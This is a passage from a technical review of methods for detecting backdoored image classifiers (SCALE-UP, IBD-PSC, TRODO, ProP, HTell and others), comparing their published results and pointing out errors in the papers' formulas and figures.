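Clean images of some classes keep their label under scaling more often than those of others, which causes false alarms in the stable classes. If the defender has some clean images of each class, Guo and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores and use these to adjust the score of any new image that the model puts in that class. The formula in the paper is

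adjusted score = SPC − μ/σ

where SPC, for "scaled prediction consistency", is the original score. The brackets appear to be missing, because the usual way to normalise a score is (SPC − μ)/σ.

The two formulas can rank images in opposite orders. Suppose two images both score 0.8. Clean images in the first image's class have a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while those in the second image's class have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second image is far more unusual for its class, and the usual formula reflects this by giving the first image 0.5 and the second 6. The printed formula gives them −0.7 and −1.2, so it rates the more unusual image as less suspicious. However, Guo and colleagues mention balancing the formula's "two terms", which fits the printed version better, so it is unclear from the text alone what they computed.

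### Results by trigger

The comparison included three detectors besides STRIP: ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads its edges; DeepSweep, which applies a series of image transformations; and the frequency detector of Zeng and colleagues. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger | STRIP | ShrinkPad | DeepSweep | Frequency | SCALE-UP, no clean images | SCALE-UP, 100 clean images per class |
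|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.951 | 0.967 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.889 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| Physical | 0.971 | 0.631 | 0.946 | 0.881 | 0.969 | 0.970 |
| Clean-label, full-size perturbation | 0.671 | 0.869 | 0.743 | 0.851 | 0.816 | 0.830 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.531 | 0.506 | 0.461 | 0.918 | 0.925 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.729 | 0.497 | 0.945 | 0.945 |
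| Average | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.928 | 0.933 |

SCALE-UP was slightly worse than STRIP on BadNets and far better on the two triggers that STRIP failed to detect. Giving SCALE-UP clean images barely improved its results. The results on Tiny ImageNet were similar. STRIP scored 0.501 on WaNet and 0.471 on ISSBA, while SCALE-UP without clean images scored 0.943 and 0.948. SCALE-UP's score on ISSBA fell to 0.767 with a different network, VGG-19.

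Detection seems to depend on scaling in particular, not on just any disturbance of the image. When Guo and colleagues added random noise of increasing strength instead of multiplying the pixel values, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.724, and the scores for WaNet and ISSBA fell to 0.497 and 0.421.

SCALE-UP also did well on a source-specific attack, probably because scaling adds no content from other classes. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.971, compared with 0.617 for STRIP. Making every class a target lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC only to about 0.88.

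SCALE-UP depends on the network having learned the trigger thoroughly. At a poisoning rate of 0.4%, the BadNets trigger worked less than 70% of the time. SCALE-UP still had an AUROC above 0.95 for the triggered images that fooled the model, and above 0.8 for all triggered images, including those on which the trigger failed.

Guo and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that trains the model to stop predicting the target label when triggered images are scaled. It reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. But mild random noise sharply reduced the attack's success rate, though it had little effect on the ordinary backdoor. A defender could therefore add noise to every incoming image, at least against BadNets, the only trigger tested.

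They also warn that SCALE-UP may fail on simple datasets such as MNIST and GTSRB, where a network can overfit to both clean and triggered images.

### What clipping does to the image

*IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) and *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) both traced many of SCALE-UP's errors to clipping.

Scaling can erase a white trigger on a darker background. The trigger's pixels already have the maximum value of 1. If the pixels around it have a value of 0.3, a factor of 3 raises them to 0.9, and a factor of 5 or more turns them white, so the trigger is no longer visible. The model may then stop predicting the target label, in which case SCALE-UP passes the image as clean. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it lets white pixels grow to values such as 5 or 11. Scaling can also hide faint triggers. Pal and colleagues show a blended trigger that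 has practically disappeared from a CIFAR-10 image at a factor of 7, and the scores for clean and blended images in their tests were indistinguishable.

Clipping and scaling also cause false alarms on clean images with extreme pixel values. Black pixels stay at 0 and white pixels stay at 1, so a picture made only of these two does not change and scores 1. Handwritten digits come close to this, which may be another reason for the trouble on MNIST. Dark objects can cause false alarms too, because pixels of 0.02 and 0.05 rise only to 0.22 and 0.55 at a factor of 11, so the object keeps its shape and the model still recognises it. Occasionally a false alarm occurs because scaling turns the whole picture white and the model happens to give a blank image the same label as the original.

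Hou and colleagues repeated the tests of SCALE-UP with several triggers. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.942 for ISSBA, close to the original result, but 0.672 for WaNet, down from 0.925 in the original paper. It was 0.644 for the blended trigger, which the original paper had not tested. On GTSRB, the AUROC was 0.733 for ISSBA, 0.579 for the blended trigger and 0.309 for WaNet. The WaNet score means that predictions for warped traffic signs changed more readily under scaling than predictions for clean ones. Yiming Li co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably does not explain the lower scores.

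The false alarms are more worrying than these averages. At the threshold Hou and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP flagged 19–29% of clean images from classes other than the target and 54–94% of clean images from the target class, so a user would lose most of the genuine images in that class. Even for BadNets, where SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.962, it flagged 29% of clean images from other classes and 73% from the target class.

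### Scaling the network instead

A pixel has a maximum value, but the weights and inner values of a network do not. Hou and colleagues therefore leave the image alone and amplify the network. Their detector, IBD-PSC, works on batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks use to keep inner values in a steady range. Such a layer turns an incoming value a into

b = γ × (a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

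where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the values at that point, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned. Multiplying both γ and β by 1.5 makes every output of the layer 1.5 times as large. If ten such layers in a row simply passed the increase on, the final values would be about 58 times as large. Real networks do not behave so neatly, but Hou and colleagues found that amplifying more layers did produce larger values at the end of the network.

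Amplifying a clean network's parameters lowers its confidence in its original labels at almost the same rate for images with and without a trigger. In a backdoored network, confidence falls for clean images but hardly changes for triggered ones. Hou and colleagues observed this with BadNets, WaNet and BATT, an attack whose trigger is a 16-degree rotation of the image.

The defender first has to decide how many layers to amplify. IBD-PSC starts with the last batch-normalisation layer and adds earlier ones, one at a time, until the amplified network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. If this takes k layers, the defender makes five versions of the network, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified. The score is the average confidence of the five versions in the label that the original network gave:

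PSC(x) = [p₁(y′) + p₂(y′) + p₃(y′) + p₄(y′) + p₅(y′)] / 5

where y′ is that label. IBD-PSC flags the image if the score is above 0.9.

For a triggered image, the five confidences might be 0.98, 0.97, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.96, which average 0.97, so IBD-PSC flags it. For a clean image, they might be 0.62, 0.40, 0.21, 0.10 and 0.07, which average 0.28. The defender needs no triggered images. Hou and colleagues used 100 clean images and found that 25 were enough for most attacks.

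Detection depends on which layers are amplified. Amplifying every batch-normalisation layer lowered the AUROC for one clean-label attack from 0.980 to 0.224, and starting from the first layer instead of the last lowered it to 0.450. One suggested explanation is that some triggers still resemble ordinary image features in the early layers, so amplification cannot separate the two.

### The class with the widest spread

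Hou and colleagues support the method with a theorem about the values inside a backdoored network. They assume that the values for each class follow a bell curve around that class's centre. They argue that the target class must have the widest curve, because the trigger must cause images of every kind to be classified as that class. The theorem states that amplification can make the inner values as large as the defender likes, and that beyond some size the network assigns every input to the target class.

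A one-dimensional example shows why the widest curve is highest far from the class centres. Suppose an ordinary class has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target class has its centre at 3 and a standard deviation of 2. A point at −10 is closer to the ordinary centre, but it is 10 standard deviations from that centre and only 6.5 from the target's, so the target's curve is more than a trillion times higher there. Amplification pushes clean images far out in this way, so they lose their original label, while triggered images already have the target label and keep it.

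Some of the assumptions are doubtful. The derivation needs a trigger whose length, as Wang, Kundu and colleagues use the term, is far below 1. Hou and colleagues say this holds for BadNets because the patch is small, but even a white three-by-three patch can have a length of about 2. Hou and colleagues' own single-layer experiments also contradict the theorem in some cases. For the Adap-Patch attack, multiplying the first batch-normalisation layer by 100,000 moved only 0.44% of clean images to the target class. For BadNets, multiplying the fifteenth layer by the same factor moved 29% of them, hardly more than a factor of 100 did. Hou and colleagues therefore spread a small increase over many layers, which works better in practice, but their proof does not cover it.

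The theorem also suggests that clean images from the target class are likely to cause false alarms, because they should keep their label under amplification, just as triggered images do. Using confidence instead of the label helps to separate the two, because confidence on clean images often falls even when the label stays the same. With BadNets, a version of IBD-PSC that checked only labels flagged 88% of clean target-class images, while the version that uses confidence flagged 0.2%. However, the confidence version still flagged 18% with the blended trigger and 69% with WaNet.

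### Thirteen attacks

The tests covered thirteen attacks on CIFAR-10, most with 10% of the training images poisoned. The tests also included TeCo, another detector from 2023, which applies different kinds of corruption to an image and checks whether the predicted label is equally robust to all of them. The table gives the AUROC for each attack, with the average in the last row.

| Attack | Distinguishing feature | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
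|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | 0.931 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 1.000 |
| Blended | Faint full-size picture | 0.453 | 0.675 | 0.644 | 0.998 |
| Physical | Trigger varies in place and appearance | 0.884 | 0.748 | 0.969 | 0.972 |
| Input-aware | Separate patch for each image | 0.962 | 0.909 | 0.967 | 0.983 |
| WaNet | Slight warp | 0.469 | 0.923 | 0.672 | 0.984 |
| ISSBA | Hidden text string | 0.364 | 0.901 | 0.942 | 1.000 |
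| BATT | Rotation | 0.449 | 0.914 | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Label-Consistent | Correct labels | 0.668 | 0.818 | 0.943 | 0.980 |
| NARCISSUS | Correct labels | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.673 | 0.939 |
| TaCT | Source-specific | 0.431 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.986 |
| BPP | Fewer colour levels | 0.331 | 0.992 | 0.860 | 0.990 |
| SRA | Attacker edits the weights | 0.550 | 0.933 | 0.580 | 0.976 |
| Adap-Patch | Built to evade detectors | 0.858 | 0.947 | 0.941 | 0.999 |
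| Average | | 0.639 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.985 |

The paper's averages are unreliable. It reports an average of 0.731 for SCALE-UP on the first seven attacks, but the seven scores average 0.874. IBD-PSC ranks first with either average, and its lowest score on any attack is 0.939. The table also shows that SCALE-UP does not do well on every source-specific attack. It scored 0.971 on the one that Guo and colleagues built, but 0.614 on TaCT.

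IBD-PSC did nearly as well on GTSRB traffic signs, with scores from 0.940 to 0.986, and at least as well on 200 ImageNet classes. On models without a backdoor, it flagged 2–3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, about 6–7% of GTSRB images and less than 0.4% of ImageNet images. The rates can be higher in backdoored models. With WaNet, BATT and SRA, they were 8–10% for clean CIFAR-10 images from classes other than the target.

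For one attack with 0.5% of the images poisoned, Hou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.936, a true positive rate of 79% and a false positive rate of 86%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because a detector with those true and false positive rates could have an AUROC of at most about 0.82. The figures at a poisoning rate of 1% are plausible, with the detector catching every triggered image and flagging 13% of the clean ones.

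### Attackers who expect amplification

Hou and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks, each with BadNets, WaNet and BATT. In the first, the attacker trains the model to stay accurate on clean images when the defender amplifies it, so that its confidence on those images no longer drops. The AUROC stayed above 0.93 in eleven of twelve settings and fell to 0.819 in the other. The defence held because IBD-PSC chooses which layers to amplify based on the error rate. It started with ten layers on an ordinary backdoored model but fifteen on the adapted model, including layers that the attacker had not trained the model to withstand. Hou and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who prepared for every possible choice of layers, which would be harder to detect.

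The second attack lowers the model's confidence in the target class for triggered images after amplification. It weakened detection more than the first attack but also reduced accuracy more. With BadNets, the mildest setting reduced the AUROC to 0.877 and clean accuracy to 83%, compared with 94% for a model without a backdoor. With WaNet, the strongest setting gave an AUROC of 0.887 and a clean accuracy of 85%. Hou and colleagues consider such a drop easy to notice, though a buyer has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

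Unlike SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC requires the defender to edit the network's weights, so it needs white-box access and cannot check a model behind an online service. It also needs batch-normalisation layers, which many newer image models, such as vision transformers, normally lack. Running the five versions at once takes five times the memory, and running them in turn takes five times as long.

### Pasting parts of one image onto another

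*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for users who see only labels. The method needs 30 clean images. Like STRIP, it starts from the idea that a trigger overrides other content, but it cuts and pastes image content instead of blending it, so the trigger keeps its full strength.

The defender pastes the centre of the incoming image onto the same place in each clean image, then records the share of combined images that take the incoming image's label and the share that keep the clean image's label. The defender then pastes the centre of each clean image onto the incoming one and records the same two shares. If the incoming image has a trigger in its centre, nearly all the clean images given that centre should take the target label. If the trigger is in a corner, the incoming image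 should keep the target label whatever is pasted over its centre. A fifth measure is the share of noisy copies of the incoming image that keep its label.

Fu and colleagues repeat this for 16 sizes of the central region, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and 16 strengths of noise, so each measure yields 16 numbers. For each measure, they fit a novelty detector, which learns what is normal from clean examples and scores how far a new case departs from it. A final novelty detector combines the five scores. The method requires no triggered images and no assumption about whether a trigger makes the label more or less stable.

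| Dataset | Trigger | STRIP | Pasting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pixel, each digit becomes the next | 0.457 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two shapes that must appear together | 0.967 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 0.510 | 0.924 |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 0.424 | 0.992 |
| GTSRB | Patch in random positions | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| GTSRB | Colour filter over the whole image | 0.402 | 0.930 |
| YouTube Faces | Sunglasses | 0.918 | 0.986 |
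| ImageNet, 200 classes | ISSBA | 0.875 | 0.984 |

The AUROC was at least 0.924 on all 15 combinations of dataset and trigger. With a threshold set on another 100 clean images, the method caught 87–100% of triggered images and usually flagged less than 5% of clean ones. In the hardest case, WaNet on CIFAR-10, it caught 87% of triggered images and flagged 11% of clean ones.

STRIP consistently fails to detect WaNet, one of the newer triggers, on CIFAR-10, where three groups obtained AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.51. For ISSBA, its scores range from 0.364 on CIFAR-10 to 0.875 on the ImageNet photographs, so its performance on that trigger depends heavily on the dataset and the model.

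Pasting contributes little to detecting WaNet. Without the noise measure, the AUROC fell to 0.508 on CIFAR-10 and 0.746 on GTSRB. On GTSRB, weak noise changed the predicted labels of warped images but not those of clean images, which is the opposite of the pattern SCALE-UP uses to detect poisoning. This may explain why Guo and colleagues had so little success when they replaced scaling with noise, because their score flags an image only if its label stays the same.

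The method's main drawback is that one check takes 16 × 90 = 1,440 queries, compared with five extra queries for SCALE-UP. Each region size requires 30 combined images in each direction, and each noise strength requires 30 noisy copies. Fu and colleagues did not find a straightforward way to build an adaptive attack, so the method's resistance to one remains untested. They suggest that such an attack would need a trigger spread over the image and about as robust to noise as ordinary content.

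### Finding poisoned training images by scaling

A developer can also apply the scaling test to every image in a suspect training set. Pal and colleagues aimed to do this without trusted clean images or a hand-chosen threshold. They still multiplied the pixel values, but changed each image first to reduce the damage from clipping.

One method subtracts a small constant τ from every pixel and multiplies the result by a mask m, which keeps the parts of the image where the trigger has its effect and suppresses the rest. Subtracting τ lets the trigger survive larger scaling factors. A pixel of 0.20 turns white at a factor of 5, but subtracting 0.05 lowers it to 0.15, which stays below white up to a factor of 6. The mask hides dark objects that would otherwise keep a clean image's label stable.

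The score compares the original label with the labels of the masked copies at 11 scaling factors, from 2 to 12. Each match counts as +1 and each mismatch as −1, and the score is their average. An image whose label holds at nine factors scores (9 − 2)/11 = 0.64, and one whose label holds at three scores (3 − 8)/11 = −0.45. The score is positive when the label holds at more than half of the factors, so zero is a natural dividing line.

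The developer does not know the mask, so the algorithm has to find the mask and the poisoned images together. It gives each training image i a marker wᵢ, which is 1 if the image counts as poisoned and 0 if it counts as clean, and solves two linked problems:

- Given the markers, find the mask that best preserves the model's output probabilities under scaling for the images marked as poisoned.
- Given the mask, choose the markers that minimise the sum of (1 − wᵢ) × scoreᵢ over all images.

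The second problem sums the scores of only the images marked as clean. Marking the image with a score of 0.64 as poisoned keeps 0.64 out of the sum, and marking the image with a score of −0.45 as clean lowers the sum by 0.45. The optimisation therefore separates the images by the sign of their scores, so the developer does not have to set a threshold.

Pal and colleagues report that their method often beats existing ones, with an average AUROC about 4–36% higher. Hou and colleagues ran the published code on three poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets and compared the method with IBD-PSC, which can also score training images.

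| Attack | Optimised scaling: AUROC | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged | IBD-PSC: AUROC | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.980 | 100% | 14.4% | 1.000 | 100% | 6.6% |
| WaNet | 0.747 | 55.1% | 18.6% | 0.998 | 100% | 8.1% |
| BATT | 0.986 | 99.1% | 13.1% | 0.994 | 100% | 7.9% |

The optimised score did much worse on WaNet than its developers, Pal and colleagues, had reported. Hou and colleagues suspect this is because they, unlike Pal and colleagues, trained with WaNet's additional noisy images. The comparison with IBD-PSC is also uneven, since only IBD-PSC had a set of clean images.

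Hou and colleagues removed the images that IBD-PSC flagged and trained new models on the rest. The attack success rate fell below 1% for all three attacks. They removed between 7,985 and 9,119 images to get rid of about 5,000 poisoned ones. Compared with the backdoored models, clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 89.3% for BadNets, from 94.8% to 87.8% for WaNet, and from 93.9% to 86.0% for BATT.

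## 2024–2026: Probabilities under noise, dropout and unfamiliar inputs

SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC test whether an image keeps its predicted label when a defender changes the image or the network. Since 2024, several groups have looked for a more general sign of a backdoor: a bias towards the target class. If training has produced this bias, it may appear even when the input is random noise, an image unlike anything in the training set, or an ordinary image processed with part of the network disabled. A buyer could then detect the backdoor without seeing a triggered image.

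### Confidence in unfamiliar images

A digit classifier has to answer with a digit even when someone shows it a photograph of a fish. Ideally, it would spread its probability over all ten digits. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, introduced TRODO, a model-level detector that measures how easily a model departs from this ideal. It uses the ID-score, the highest probability that the model gives to any class:

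ID(x) = the largest of p₁(x), …, pₘ(x)

The ID-score is the probability a model gives its predicted class, so with ten classes it ranges from 0.1 to 1. TRODO computes it on images that belong to none of the classes. "ID" stands for "in-distribution", meaning similar to the training data. The score has this name because models tend to give a higher top probability to familiar images than to unfamiliar ones.

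Mirzaei and colleagues attribute backdoored models' undue confidence to overfitting on the trigger. They argue that this overfitting distorts the boundaries between classes and leaves "blind spots", where the model assigns high confidence to inputs that resemble nothing in the clean training data. To check this, they added the triggers of eight attacks to unfamiliar inputs such as random noise. The backdoored models gave these inputs much higher in-distribution (ID) scores than a clean model did.

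They also prove, for a linear model and a simplified two-layer network, that sensitivity to small input changes grows at least in proportion to

(number of poisoned images / number of clean images) × length of the trigger

The poisoning rate and the trigger's length also determine an attack's strength in the theory of Wang, Kundu and colleagues. But the proof covers least-squares regression, so it is only a rough guide to deep classifiers.

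### From a small change to a verdict

A buyer does not have the trigger, so TRODO searches for a small change with a similar effect:

1. Take a set of images and distort each one heavily by warping it, rotating it and pasting a piece of it elsewhere, in random order.
2. Record the model's ID-score for each distorted image.
3. Adjust the pixels in ten steps, each in the direction that raises the ID-score, and keep the total change below a limit ε.
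4. Record the ID-score again and compute how much it rose.
5. Average the rises, and flag the model if the average exceeds a threshold.

The distorted images keep some colours and textures of the originals, so they lie near class boundaries, where a small change is more likely to reach a blind spot. If three such images start with ID-scores of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18 and end with 0.90, 0.95 and 0.85, the average rise is 0.75.

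Any network becomes confident if the pixels change enough, so the limit ε on that change matters. The defender takes a clean model of the same architecture, trained on another dataset, and sets ε to the smallest change that raises this model's average ID-score to 0.5. The defender then fits a bell curve to 50 values from the clean model and places the threshold so that all 50 would fall below it with a probability of 95%. This requires about 99.9% of the curve to lie below the threshold, since 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95.

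The published threshold for ResNet-18 is 1.15, but a rise in probability cannot exceed 1, so the algorithm as written would never flag a model. The derivation of the threshold uses −ln(1 − S), where S is the rise, and on that scale 1.15 corresponds to a rise of 0.68. The clean model's average rise is less than 0.5 by construction, so a suspect model's rise must be much larger for the algorithm to flag it.

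TRODO needs white-box access to follow the gradients. It works best with some clean images from the training distribution, but a version called TRODO-Zero uses distorted Tiny ImageNet pictures instead.

### Standard and adversarially trained models

Mirzaei and colleagues tested ResNet-18 models on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and PubFig, a set of celebrity faces. For each dataset, they used 160 clean models and 160 backdoored ones (20 for each of eight attacks), so random guessing would be right half the time.

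They repeated the test with adversarially trained models. In adversarial training, the developer keeps altering the training images slightly in whatever way most misleads the network, so that it learns to resist such changes. An attacker who controls training can train a model this way on poisoned data. Many earlier detectors rely on the effect of small changes to an image or on the width of a class's margin, and adversarial training can alter both.

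Mirzaei and colleagues argue that their signature survives adversarial training because such training protects a model only on images like those it has seen. In an earlier experiment they cite, the top probability from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.735, which fell to 0.174 after small changes to the images.

The table gives the share of models each detector judged correctly, averaged over the five datasets. The FreeEagle detector searches for inner-layer values that give one class an unusually high probability.

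| Detector | One target, standard training | One target, adversarial training | All-to-all, standard training | All-to-all, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7% | 87.3% | 87.5% | 86.1% |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% | 77.0% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| FreeEagle | 76.3% | 72.3% | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| MM-BD | 79.3% | 62.1% | 48.7% | 37.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 49.4% | 23.1% | 17.7% |

For attacks with a single target, adversarial training lowered MM-BD's score by 17 percentage points and TRODO's by only three. Mirzaei and colleagues claim that TRODO improves on earlier methods by 24.8 points on adversarially trained models. That figure compares TRODO with a detector that scored 62.5%, but FreeEagle scored 72.3%, so TRODO's lead is 15 points.

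The all-to-all results for the older detectors look odd. Half of the models are clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 50%. To score only 23.1%, Neural Cleanse must have flagged at least 54% of the clean models, although Mirzaei and colleagues say they set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate. TRODO's own score is therefore more reliable here than its lead over the others.

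### What lowers TRODO's accuracy

TRODO did worst on ISSBA, with an average accuracy of 83% over the five datasets and 68% on MNIST. It averaged 86% on the clean-label sine-wave attack, 90% on both WaNet and BadNets, and 99% on BPP, which reduces the number of colour levels. The eight scores for traffic signs average 90.8%, but the published figure for all attacks on that dataset combined is 96.6%, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong. Lowering the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% reduced average accuracy only from 90.7% to 88.8%.

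The choice of unfamiliar images mattered more. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 models was 97% with STL-10, a set of similar photographs, and 79% with the greyscale clothing in Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST models, it was 71% with STL-10 and 95% with Fashion-MNIST. A buyer who doesn't know what the training images looked like may choose a set that gives lower accuracy.

Results also depend on the ID-score of 0.5 used to set ε. With a score of 0.3, accuracy fell from 91% to 75% on MNIST and to 80% on CIFAR-10. The default was the best of seven values on four of the five datasets, so the main results may be partly due to a lucky choice of setting.

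On the public models of the TrojAI programme, about half of which have backdoors, TRODO's accuracy fell from 86% in the first round to 61% in round 11. K-Arm, a faster form of trigger search, was more accurate in three of the five rounds for which both have results, but in the later rounds it took around 27 minutes per model, compared with about two for TRODO.

Mirzaei and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. The first trains the model to be less confident on familiar images and more confident on unfamiliar ones, and it lowered TRODO's accuracy on single-target attacks from 90.7% to 85.3%. The second is meant to shrink the rise in confidence that TRODO measures, and it had its largest effect on all-to-all attacks, where accuracy fell from 87.5% to 75.9%. But the formula printed for the second attack would increase the difference between the two sets of probabilities, the opposite of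 its stated aim. Unless this is a misprint, an attack that did reduce the difference might do more damage.

### Noise in every layer

*ProP* (Ren and Li, 2024), short for "propagation perturbation", adds random noise to the output of each layer instead of searching for a harmful change. The noise has a standard deviation of 100, large enough to drown out the input's effect. The defender runs the network many times on arbitrary inputs and counts how often it predicts each class.

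The resulting shares hardly depend on the inputs and serve as a fingerprint of the model. Clean models' predictions were spread across several classes, while backdoored models predicted the target class nearly 100% of the time. Ren and Li suggest that a large network has spare capacity, overfits to the target class and assigns it a disproportionate part of the output space.

They summarise the shares in a "benign score":

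β = (1 − p_max) × s_rest / s_all

Here p_max is the largest share, s_all is the standard deviation of all the shares, and s_rest is the standard deviation without the largest one. Suppose ten classes win 30%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 8%, 5%, 4%, 2%, 1% and 0% of the runs. Then s_all is 0.098, s_rest is 0.076, and β is 0.54. If one class wins 97% of the runs and three others win 1% each, β is about 0.0005.

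The score can be misleading when a model's predictions are well balanced. If the model predicts one class in 19% of the runs and each of the other nine in 9%, s_rest is zero, so β is zero and the model looks backdoored. Real models are unlikely to produce exactly equal shares, but using p_max alone would avoid the problem.

Ren and Li averaged the benign score over ten models for each combination of dataset and attack. LIRA, the attack in the last row, optimises a faint trigger.

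| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.576 | 0.305 | 0.483 |
| BadNets | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Blended | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.024 |
| Physical | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.017 |
| Input-aware | 0.000 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| LIRA | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

ProP reportedly detected every backdoor with a threshold chosen from such results. The gap between clean and backdoored models is wide in all three datasets, but the evidence for a general rule is thin. The averages don't show how much individual models vary, and the five attacks do not include WaNet, ISSBA, a clean-label trigger or a source-specific one. An all-to-all attack might well go undetected, because it gives the model no single class to default to. Certified detectors also add noise, but they come with proofs of which triggers they can detect.

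The pull towards the target class also depends on network size. Ren and Li trained BadNets models for traffic signs with six to nine convolutional layers. The benign score was 0.253 with six layers, 0.066 with seven, 0.015 with eight and 0.003 with nine. The score for six layers is close to that of the clean CIFAR-100 models, so a threshold that suits large networks could miss a backdoor in a small one.

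Ren and Li compare ProP's 100% accuracy with 95.72% for the one-pixel signature and about 97% for Neural Cleanse. The 95.72% matches the accuracy that Huang and colleagues published for MNIST, a dataset on which Ren and Li did not test ProP, so the comparison probably mixes results from different models.

### Random features for the last layers

ProP's noise passes through every layer of the network, including the final one, where much of the bias may arise. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, tested that part of the network alone. Their detector, HTell, divides a classifier into a backbone, which turns an image into a list of features, and a head, which turns the features into logits. In ResNet-18, the backbone produces 512 features, and the head is a single layer that computes a weighted sum of them for each class. HTell feeds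 random features to the head and records the probabilities for each class.

A small bias in the weights has a large effect here. Suppose each of the 512 features is a random number between 0 and 1, and the target class's weights are on average 0.01 higher than those of another class. The target's logit is then higher by 512 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2.56 on average. A gap of that size makes the target class about 13 times as probable as the other.

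The companion paper, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), explains how poisoning can produce such a bias. When the network trains on a poisoned image with features f and gives the target class a probability p, the training step adds a multiple of (1 − p) × f to that class's weights and a multiple of (1 − p) to its bias term. In many networks the features are never negative, so poisoned images can only increase the target class's weights.

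Clean images of the target class have the same effect, so part of the signal may be ordinary class imbalance. If an attacker poisons 10% of CIFAR-10, drawn evenly from all classes, the target label is on 9,500 training images and every other label is on 4,500. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the counts are 5,450 and 4,950, so the classes are nearly balanced. In a test with patch triggers, HTell detected all 48 models poisoned at 10% and 43 of 48 poisoned at 1%, so imbalance cannot explain the whole effect.

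HTell uses one of two indicators, depending on the architecture. For N random feature vectors, where pₙ,ᵢ is the probability of class i for vector n, they are

average confidence of class i = (p₁,ᵢ + p₂,ᵢ + … + p_N,ᵢ) / N

probability norm of class i = √(p₁,ᵢ² + p₂,ᵢ² + … + p_N,ᵢ²)

The norm gives more weight than the average does to a class that only some vectors activate strongly. A class with a probability of 0.5 for each of four vectors has an average of 0.5 and a norm of 1. A class with probabilities of 1, 1, 0 and 0 has the same average but a norm of 1.41. HTell flags the model if the highest class value exceeds a threshold, and reports that class as the target.

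### Cost and access

HTell checks a model without images, gradients or optimisation, so Yu and colleagues call it "data-free". It took about 13 milliseconds per model on a graphics card and 83 on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. However, they first trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the indicator, the threshold and the type of random numbers for each architecture. Someone with a new architecture would have to repeat this work, which requires training data.

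Detection works better when the random numbers resemble the features that the head normally receives. ResNet-18 features are never negative, and uniform numbers between 0 and 1 detected 99% of its backdoors, compared with 81% for numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. For EfficientNet, whose features can be negative, uniform numbers detected 63% and bell-curve numbers detected 97%.

The defender must be able to send features straight to the head, which is a form of grey-box access. This is easy with a downloaded model but impossible with an online service that accepts only images.

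### Results for more than 6,000 models

The main test covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues compared HTell with other detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. BARBIE uses optimisation to examine the later layers, and the weight check compares only the average final-layer weight of each class.

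| Detector | Backdoored models detected | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
| Weight check | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |

MM-BD did far worse here than in its developers' tests, where it detected at least 77% of the CIFAR-10 models for every trigger. Mirzaei and colleagues also got better results with it on standard single-target attacks. How a group trains its test models may matter as much as the choice of detector. HTell also had an advantage because its thresholds were set on models from the same group.

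HTell also flagged 119 of 120 classifiers in which the user had trained a head on someone else's backdoored backbone, and none of 60 clean classifiers. The bias can therefore reach a head that the attacker did not train.

Clean-label and all-to-all attacks may not produce a single peak, so the ordinary rule does not apply to them. For these attacks, Yu and colleagues compared the whole profile of class scores with the average profile of clean models. This variant detected 98% of 88 clean-label backdoors and 99% of 700 all-to-all backdoors, but it flagged three of the 30 clean models in the clean-label test. It does not identify the target classes.

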